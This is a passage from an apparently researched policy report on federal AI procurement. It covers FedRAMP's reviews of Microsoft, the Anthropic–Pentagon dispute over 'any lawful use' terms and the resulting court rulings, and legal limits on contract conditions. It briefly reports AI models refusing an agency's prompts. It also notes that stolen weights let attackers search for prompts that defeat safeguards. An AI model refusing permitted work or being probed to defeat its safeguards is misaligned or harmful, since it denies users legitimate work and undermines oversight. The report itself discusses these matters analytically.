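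FedRAMP's current scope rule might not have prevented the mistake, because Microsoft did not know that the consumer system could affect agency data. An AI developer could make the same mistake about a research cluster it believed was isolated from the servers agencies use.

The Cyber Safety Review Board also found that the government's rules did not consistently require sound security practices. A provider could therefore have passed an honest assessment and still lacked some of the controls that would have stopped the hackers. The board recommended that NIST update SP 800-53 to deal better with attacks on cloud identity systems, and that FedRAMP add a process for special reviews after serious incidents.

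FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a separate Microsoft product for more sensitive data, went wrong in a different way. In 2020 the reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers, starting with the email service as a test. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions, but still did not have the diagrams they wanted. Microsoft told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for such diagrams and that it had supplied the information in other ways.

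FedRAMP ended that review and restarted it with a new team in 2024. The team managed to examine only two of the product's many services, email and Teams, and found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. FedRAMP approved the whole product anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a report warning agencies about the unknown risks.

The reviewers' main reason for approving GCC High was that several agencies already depended on it. The Justice Department had granted its own authority to operate in early 2020, and FedRAMP allowed other agencies to adopt the product during the review. By 2024, a refusal would have caused serious trouble for the government as well as Microsoft, so FedRAMP had lost most of its leverage before it decided. An agency that saw the certification but did not read the warning could reasonably have assumed that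 someone had checked every service.

The Justice Department later learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain its government systems, including GCC High. The department's rules allowed only US citizens to do such work unless it granted a waiver. Microsoft acknowledged that it had left these engineers out of its written security plan for GCC High, but said it had told department officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using engineers in China to maintain government systems.

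Microsoft appears to have taken security more seriously after the 2023 intrusion. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who served on the Board, wrote that he had seen significant effort by the company to improve its basic security. Microsoft announced its main security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, a few months after the intrusion became public. The embarrassment of the attack is a more likely cause of this effort than certification, which the affected product already had. Joyce was describing effort rather than results. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had read sensitive corporate email, and it later said they had reached some of its source code.

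### Did the rules spread to commercial products?

Purchasing rules would be much more valuable if they also protected customers outside government. Schoemaker argues that companies often extend federal requirements to their commercial business. His main evidence is that NIST's cybersecurity framework has become a "de facto standard" worldwide, a description he takes from NIST's own summary of public comments.

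The popularity of the NIST framework is weak evidence for the power of purchasing, because NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance for companies. They may have adopted it because it was free and useful. Its popularity also doesn't show that they became more secure, since a company can organise its security programme around a framework without running the programme well.

Section 508, the accessibility law Tillipman uses as her model, is a better example of how purchasing rules could spread. Software suits the process she describes because a company that has made a program work with a screen reader, which reads text aloud to blind users, can include that feature in every copy at almost no cost.

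The spread of suppliers' accessibility reports is easier to show than an improvement in their products. A university may ask for a report because agencies do, but the report can describe a product that blind students still struggle to use. A good test would compare similar products before and after the rule, some with federal customers and some without. It would also have to separate the effect of section 508 from that of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which people have used to sue businesses over inaccessible websites. That law applies to many companies whether or not they sell to the government.

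Security improvements may spread to other customers less easily than accessibility improvements, because any customer can find out whether a program works with a screen reader, but few can tell whether a cloud company replaces its signing keys. A supplier can also limit some protections to a separate government version, as cloud companies often have.

Edwards' study provides weak evidence that CISA's KEV catalog had a wider influence. Organisations in his sample, few of which had to follow CISA's orders, took about six months to fix half of the flaws in the catalog and 621 days to fix half of the others. A larger share of the catalog's flaws are critical, which explains part of the difference, but organisations still fixed critical flaws in the catalog 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws. Companies may have been following CISA's list. They may also have hurried because they learned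 from other sources that attackers were already using these flaws. If the list did influence them, it did so as free public information, without any contract.

### CSET's five lessons for AI

Schoemaker draws five lessons from cybersecurity purchasing for future rules on AI. The cases support some of them much better than others.

- Match the requirements to the risk. He criticises OMB's AI rules of the time for setting the same minimum practices for a robot arm that sorts goods and a system that guides a missile. CMMC supports this lesson as a matter of cost, since the Pentagon's plan to inspect most of its suppliers collapsed under objections. It does not yet show that inspecting fewer suppliers catches the worst failures.
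- Verify suppliers' claims, with more checks where the risk is greater. This is the best-supported lesson, because so many defence suppliers claimed to meet requirements that they did not meet. GSA's AI clause is open to the same problem where a contractor relies on a developer's written attestation.
- Train the officials who buy the technology. Pentagon auditors found in 2019 that officials had failed to mark sensitive documents properly or check contractors' networks. The Pentagon did not introduce its training requirement until 2020, three years after suppliers had to comply, and in 2023 its inspector general found that some staff were still not completing the training. The cases show that untrained buyers are a problem, but not how much training would help.
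- Use outside auditors but leave the final decision to the government. Schoemaker considered FedRAMP a success in this respect, but he was writing seven months before it approved GCC High. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessment firms hired by Microsoft had privately admitted that they could not get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. The government did keep the final decision, and it approved the product without the information. An official's power to refuse is of little use once agencies cannot do without the product.
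- Require suppliers to report incidents. The defence case supports this well, because contractors' own reports of 248 incidents led to the audit that exposed their poor security. But suppliers can report only what they notice, and Microsoft learned of the 2023 intrusion from a customer.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended broader incident reporting than FedRAMP now requires. It wanted cloud companies to report every suspected attack by a foreign state on their infrastructure or corporate systems, and suggested that CISA and OMB consider requiring this in contracts. FedRAMP's rules don't require an AI developer to report that foreign spies stole model weights from a research cluster, but a contract term based on the Board's recommendation could.

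## What does a developer lose by refusing federal terms?

A leading AI developer loses little direct revenue by refusing the government's terms, but it can lose much more if the government also tells other companies not to use its products. Anthropic, the main test case, refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of its revenue, but the Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its sales to businesses that work for the military.

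### The direct revenue at stake

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Three other American AI companies got contracts with the same maximum value, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic could therefore earn at most an average of $100 million a year from its agreement.

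| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Annual rate in February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| Annual rate at the end of July 2026 | $65 billion | 0.15% |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $67 billion | 0.15% |

Anthropic grew so fast that the Pentagon agreement went from a small share of its revenue to a negligible one within six months. The February figure comes from Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, and the July figure comes from a Reuters report that relied on one unnamed source. The last row is based on quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes to Bloomberg.

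Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that all of Anthropic's government contracts together made up less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to a prospectus that Reuters saw before the company's stock market listing. At the third-quarter revenue rate, that could still be as much as $670 million a year. The prospectus figure probably leaves out federal use of Claude through Amazon or a defence contractor, because Anthropic's customer in those cases is another company.

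AI developers have also charged federal agencies very little. Perplexity offered its product for $0.25 per agency, so all 24 large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act could have bought it for $6 in total. A company that charges so little presumably hopes that federal workers will get used to the product and that agencies will pay more later. If it refused the government's terms, it would lose that opportunity but almost no current income. The opportunity may be growing more valuable. Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with GSA discounts usage of Claude, so Anthropic should earn more as agencies use it more.

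### A separate version for the government

A developer can often meet federal terms by making a separate version for the government, without changing what it sells to everyone else. OpenAI does this for its FedRAMP customers. Anthropic has Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms since March 2025.

The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of limits. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive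 cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 shows why agencies might want their own version of a model. Anthropic's commercial model refused some of the CDC's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to adapt the model's use to the agency's work.

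If a developer maintains separate government and commercial versions, security improvements to the government version may not reach commercial customers. But when the government wants fewer safeguards, the developer can remove them from the government version alone, so commercial customers stay protected.

But a separate version of its models could not settle Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company objected to two uses, whoever the customer was, and did not want to supply a special model for them.

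### The "any lawful use" policy

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand a general purchasing rule by instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services.

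Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said Anthropic was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

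The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. According to WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in the uses that worried Anthropic: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

Even if neither side wanted these uses, the restrictions could still matter to the Pentagon because the two sides might disagree about doubtful cases. For example, if an officer approves a mission and a drone then chooses among several targets, lawyers might disagree about whether the drone is an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon did not want a supplier's interpretation of the contract to decide such cases. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

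The Pentagon also worried that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a comment to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

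### From ultimatum to exclusion

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

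Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, also on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

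Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorise Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor.

The formal justification came afterwards. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day under two statutes. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

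Negotiations continued even so. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. The statutes define a supply chain risk similarly, but their differences determined the outcomes.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Name or origin | A 2010 law on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 |
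| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

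Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the President's order, Hegseth's order and the first designation on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the second designation on 8 April. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the appeals judges considered the risk of financial harm to one company less serious than the risk of interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

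In August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company was not an adversary under the 2010 law. The government had raised no supply chain concerns about Anthropic before the dispute and had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

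The Pentagon's account of the danger had also changed. Michael first claimed that Anthropic could alter or shut off Claude during an operation, but the company gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it had no access to models once the Pentagon installed them. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it for use. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the President's order violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

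A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that FASCSA does not require a bad motive. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions".

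The Pentagon feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the D.C. Circuit majority found this fear reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court relied on two pieces of evidence. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA required malicious intent.

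The two courts also disagreed about the government's motives. The appeals court found that Hegseth acted because the negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. It excused the lack of a prior hearing because the matter was urgent, noting that the Iran war began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

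The majority's practical concern was sound, since a soldier cannot negotiate with a model that refuses an instruction. But its interpretation of "manipulate" could cover almost any commercial AI model, because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hidden from its users. The ruling therefore gives the Defense Secretary wide discretion over which developers to exclude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, asks whether the same reasoning could apply to a logistics contractor that refuses to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

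### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse thinks the full court will probably grant this one, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). There was no public report of a decision by early December.

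For now, the FASCSA designation stands. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that contractors whose contracts contain the FASCSA clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report that use and stop it. It is less clear whether a contractor may still use Claude for its own administration.

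Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and GSA signed its new agreement with Anthropic a month after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Judge Lin found that eight civilian agencies, including GSA and the Treasury, acted unlawfully when they cut off Anthropic on the President's order.

The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that its products were "definitely supply chain risks", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, but according to RedState's account of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the company had allowed weapons development.

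### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Judge Lin that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. It estimated that this would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the Pentagon agreement's maximum annual value and about a seventh of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February.

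Anthropic had an interest in making this estimate large, although the government did not rebut it. The estimate was also based on the assumption that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity would stay in force. The surviving designation covers only work for the Pentagon, so it should cost the company less.

The designation affects sales most directly through contractors. If a software company has built Claude into a product it sells to the Pentagon, it must replace the model and retest the product. It may then use the new model for all its customers, since maintaining two versions costs more. Some companies reacted even where the military was not involved. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them.

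Hegseth's original ban could have done even more damage through Anthropic's cloud partners. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies that also sell to the military. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed in April to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and later agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI. The ban as written would have forced these companies to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Without their computers, Anthropic would have struggled to train new models or serve existing customers.

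Judge Lin ruled that the 2010 law gave Hegseth no power to order such a boycott. Her injunction had already suspended the boycott when Anthropic made the Amazon deal, so the deal shows little about what cloud companies would have done if the boycott had been enforceable.

Anthropic also lost its early lead in classified work. It said in 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies, but not Anthropic, on its classified systems. Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon can keep its new suppliers.

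The effect on Anthropic's reputation was mixed. Harris and Cho describe caution among contractors but a surge in public use of Claude. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it announced a confidential draft prospectus, and its stock market value later reached almost $2 trillion.

The government told Judge Lin that Anthropic's rising valuation showed it had not suffered. She replied that her injunction had prevented the worst effects. Both explanations may be partly right, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute. But its success shows that a developer can survive the loss of its Pentagon business while the courts block a wider boycott.

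### The government's dependence on Claude

The Pentagon could not immediately stop using Claude when it excluded Anthropic. It required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months after the designation. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after negotiations had collapsed. In mid-June, more than three months after the designation, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon added that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", which implies that it had relied heavily on Claude.

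The government also wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with advanced abilities to find and repair software flaws. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials that month, and news reports said the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. Michael later called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Judge Lin considered this cooperation inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its products. The D.C. Circuit gave the cooperation less weight because the court considered the government's continuing work with the company limited.

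Dependence on Claude delayed its removal but did not prevent it. FedRAMP, by contrast, approved Microsoft's GCC High despite unresolved doubts because several agencies already relied on it. The Pentagon had better alternatives to Claude than those agencies had to GCC High, because other developers had agreed to supply its classified systems. A developer that refuses federal terms is in a much weaker position if its competitors accept them. The Pentagon could also have used its choice of suppliers to demand stronger security for model weights.

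The Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove a developer's restrictions. The bar on refusals in GSA's March draft clause would have had a similar effect in civilian contracts. The Pentagon's policy shows that buyers can make a model less restricted as well as more secure. A supplier that agrees to one kind of condition may later face the other, because each administration can rewrite its contract terms.

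Seventeen former national security officials warned the D.C. Circuit in October that the designation would discourage developers from setting safeguards on how the government uses their products. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also feared future administrations would punish other companies that fell out of favour. Their warning is plausible, but little evidence yet shows what other developers will do. The companies that agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems may have kept some safeguards in their contracts or models.

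A developer can also lose by accepting the Pentagon's terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, in their personal capacities, although Google was among the companies supplying the Pentagon. AI developers compete hard for skilled researchers, and some may not want to work for a company that gives up its limits on military use.

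## How far may contracts govern conduct beyond the purchase?

A developer that objects to a federal condition can turn down the contract or ask a court to rule that the government had no power to impose the condition. Agencies have wide freedom to decide what they buy and how it must perform, but less freedom to set rules for the rest of a supplier's business. Appeals courts disagree about where the limit lies. The main cases concern prices, pay and vaccination, and no court is known to have ruled on a contract term about securing model weights or testing models before release.

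### What the Procurement Act allows

The Supreme Court said in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys. That power belongs to Congress first, so a President who wants to set terms for every agency needs a statute. Presidents have often relied on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. Congress passed it after the Hoover Commission, which studied how the executive branch was organised, found that purchasing was wasteful and uncoordinated.

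Section 121(a) of title 40 lets the President issue policies "necessary to carry out" the Act, as long as they are consistent with it. Section 101 gives the Act's purpose as an "economical and efficient system" of purchasing. On a broad reading of the two sections, the President may impose any condition closely enough connected to economy and efficiency. On a narrow reading, the President may only direct how agencies use the specific powers that the rest of the Act gives them.

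The broad reading comes from the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). In November 1978 President Carter asked companies to hold pay rises to 7% a year and keep price rises half a percentage point below their recent average. The standards were generally voluntary, but a company seeking a federal contract worth more than $5 million had to certify that it followed them. An agency could end the contract of a company that broke the standards and bar it from future business. The government expected the programme to cover about $50 billion of purchasing.

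The standards applied to a company's prices and pay in general, including on work unrelated to the government, so *Kahn* is the best precedent for a condition that covers a whole AI company. Labour unions sued, and the full court upheld the programme because it had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. The court reasoned that agencies negotiated most large purchases, so lower prices would save them money directly, and that the government would pay less in later years if the programme also slowed inflation across the economy. The court added that it was not giving the President a "blank check".

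It also rejected the argument that such a condition is really a command. Nobody has a right to a government contract, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline them.

*A Missed Opportunity*, a student note in the Cardozo Law Review, objects that the *Kahn* test places no real limit on the President. The D.C. Circuit's later cases support this criticism. In 2003 the court upheld an order that made contractors tell employees about certain labour rights, although it accepted that the order might well raise the government's costs.

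### The split over vaccines and pay

In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to require Covid-19 vaccination in their contracts. The rule covered employees who worked on or in connection with a federal contract, and anyone who shared a workplace with them. Federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers, so the order affected tens of millions of people.

The Eleventh Circuit ruled against the order in *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022). It held that the President can direct agencies only within the powers they already have. Under section 3306 of title 41, an agency may include restrictive conditions only as far as it needs them or another law authorises them. The court accepted "output-related standards" for the things an agency buys, and acknowledged that contract terms sometimes change how a supplier runs its business. But it found that a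 health rule for every contract, whatever the project, went too far. The court also applied the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance.

The Sixth Circuit held in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Biden* (2023) that the Act concerns how efficiently agencies buy things and does not let the President make contractors themselves more efficient. That distinction would matter a great deal to AI developers. The court pointed out that Presidents at first used the Act for matters such as shared government cars and new flags after Hawaii became a state. Carter was the first to cite it expressly for rules on contractors.

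The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). It said that the President was acting as a customer, not a regulator, and that the major questions doctrine does not apply to his own actions. The court reasoned that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so projects would have fewer delays and cost overruns.

Courts then divided over another of Biden's orders, which set a $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees. In *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held 2–1 that the order exceeded the President's authority. According to Wiley's *Ninth Circuit Panel Rejects EO 14026 Contractor Minimum Wage* (2024), the majority also found that the Labor Department had acted arbitrarily by not considering other wage levels. *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*, also by Wiley, explains that the Tenth Circuit had upheld the wage. One Tenth Circuit judge dissented,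 arguing that the Procurement Act itself is unconstitutional because it gives the President almost unlimited power to make policy.

| Ruling | Condition | Result | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kahn*, D.C. Circuit, 1979 | Pay and price standards | Lawful | Binding in the D.C. Circuit |
| *Georgia*, Eleventh Circuit, 2022 | Vaccination | Probably unlawful | No known order withdrawing it |
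| *Louisiana v. Biden*, Fifth Circuit, 2022 | Vaccination | Probably unlawful, under the major questions doctrine | No known order withdrawing it |
| *Kentucky*, Sixth Circuit, 2023 | Vaccination | Probably unlawful | No known order withdrawing it |
| *Mayes*, Ninth Circuit, 2023 | Vaccination | Lawful | Vacated in December 2023 |
| Tenth Circuit, 2024 | $15 minimum wage | Within the President's authority | No known order withdrawing it |
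| *Nebraska*, Ninth Circuit, 2024 | $15 minimum wage | Unlawful | Uncertain |
| Fifth Circuit, 2025 | $15 minimum wage | Lawful | Vacated in March 2025 |

The three rulings marked "probably unlawful" came at an early stage, when the courts had to decide only whether the challengers were likely to win. Biden ended the vaccine order in May 2023, and that December the Ninth Circuit vacated its ruling in *Mayes v. Biden* because there was nothing left to decide. According to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, a vacated Ninth Circuit opinion can still persuade later judges but does not bind them.

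The minimum-wage cases likewise lost their purpose when the Trump administration rescinded the order. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Biden $15 Contractor Wage Case as Moot* (2025) reports that both sides agreed the Fifth Circuit should vacate its opinion. The Labor Department asked the Ninth Circuit to vacate its opinion in *Nebraska*, according to Law360's *State of Nebraska, et al v. Lori Chavez-DeRemer, et al*, but there is no clear public account of the outcome.

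The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, and Presidents keep withdrawing the orders before it can. The Justice Department once wrote in a legal opinion that every court to consider the question had given the President broad power, but that has not been true since 2022. The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* (2024) still argues that contractor rules are a broad and important tool, and notes that administrations of both parties have used them.

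A developer can often choose where to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where Ninth Circuit law is now unsettled, but a developer based in Georgia or Ohio could rely on the narrower reading. A President who wanted a condition to be upheld in every circuit would have to write it to satisfy the strictest court.

### The constitutional line

Even if Congress authorises a condition, the Constitution may forbid it. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that funded private groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. To get the money, a group had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would make it harder to work with the prostitutes they were trying to help.

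The Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. It held that Congress may decide which activities its money will pay for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it had allowed a ban on abortion counselling in federally funded family planning projects because the clinics could still offer counselling separately with their own money. The Court admitted in 2013 that the line between conditions inside and outside a programme can be unclear, since the government could define a programme broadly enough to include almost any condition.

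This principle applies only partly to procurement. The 2013 case was about grants, but the Court has protected contractors' speech too. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), it held that the First Amendment can protect a contractor from losing his contract for criticising the local government. Judge Lin's finding that the government retaliated against Anthropic rests on the same protection.

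Most security conditions, however, concern conduct. Requiring a developer to encrypt its weights does not force it to express an opinion, so the 2013 case helps it little. It would have a better argument against a condition that controlled what it published, and some developers would say that releasing a model's weights is a form of publication. Tillipman notes that contractors are already in litigation over a certification about diversity, equity and inclusion. Those cases may show how far the government can restrict a company's other activities as a condition of federal business.

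### Limits on how agencies write the rules

Section 1707 of title 41 restricts how quickly the government can impose a new purchasing rule. As quoted in *Mayes*, it applies to a procurement policy, regulation, procedure or form that relates to the spending of appropriated funds. It covers only those with a significant effect outside the agency, or a significant cost or administrative impact on contractors. Such a rule cannot take effect until 60 days after the agency publishes it for comment in the Federal Register. An official can waive the requirement if urgent and compelling circumstances make it impracticable.

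GSA consulted companies on the June draft of its AI clause, but the final clause took effect 21 days after GSA issued it. A supplier might argue that the text had changed enough to need a new 60-day period. GSA could answer that the changes mostly reduced suppliers' duties and followed from their comments. No court is known to have ruled on this. Section 1707 probably does not cover a term that an agency writes for a single purchase, so the agency could test a new security requirement in one contract much faster than GSA could add it to all of them.

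A second limit is the preference for commercial terms. Since the 1990s, federal law has directed agencies to buy commercial products and services when these meet their needs. The purchasing rules direct agencies to limit the clauses in such contracts, as far as practicable, to those that implement a law or executive order or match customary commercial practice. They also restrict which clauses a main contractor must pass on to commercial suppliers. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has strengthened this preference in its overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

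Developers already promise business customers some security, so a security term covering the servers that run an agency's model looks fairly normal. Few commercial customers, however, could demand an inspection of an unreleased model. The preference for commercial terms does not prohibit an agency from requiring one, but the agency would need a good reason to depart from ordinary practice. An executive order could be the basis for the clause only if the order were lawful, which depends on how the dispute over the Procurement Act is resolved.

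Some military contracts are exempt from many of these rules. Tillipman reports that Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", an arrangement not covered by the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The two sides can negotiate most of the terms, although other federal law still applies.

FedRAMP has less room to govern conduct beyond the purchase, because its statute covers the security of cloud products and services that process unclassified information for agencies. It has no provisions on research laboratories or on models that agencies do not use, and FedRAMP's assessments have the same scope.

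The four requirements below range from protecting the model an agency uses to testing every model a developer makes. No court is known to have ruled on any of them, so the arguments about them are analysis based on the cases and statutes above.

### Protecting the weights that serve agencies

The government could almost certainly require a developer to protect the copy of a model that agencies use. Tampering with that copy could corrupt its answers, so the requirement is a standard for the product, and even the Eleventh Circuit would allow such a standard. FedRAMP can also impose the requirement, because its assessments cover the system that runs that copy.

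Although stealing a model leaves the agency's files and answers intact, the agency has its own reason to prevent the theft. A thief who can run the model privately can search for prompts that defeat its safeguards and then use them on the agency's version.

A bidder could still protest that a particular security level is too strict for the job. For example, an agency would find it hard to justify requiring defences against a foreign intelligence service for a tool that drafts press releases. This argument might lower the level of protection an agency could demand, but the agency could still impose a security requirement without a new statute.

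### Protecting every copy of those weights

A thief can practise attacks on a stolen copy of a model equally well whether it came from a research cluster or the serving system. If an agency has a good reason to stop attackers from studying its model, it has the same reason to want every copy protected. This is the best argument for the wider requirement, and it is stronger for an agency that uses the model to defend its networks than for one that uses it to summarise letters. The Pentagon can also rely on section 1513, which directs it to set security standards for the AI it acquires.

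However, the research cluster never handles the agency's data, and most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. The Sixth Circuit might say the requirement makes the contractor more secure without improving how the government buys. The Eleventh Circuit would object to a uniform rule that ignored the needs of each project. Developers that have already published their weights also could not comply with such a rule.

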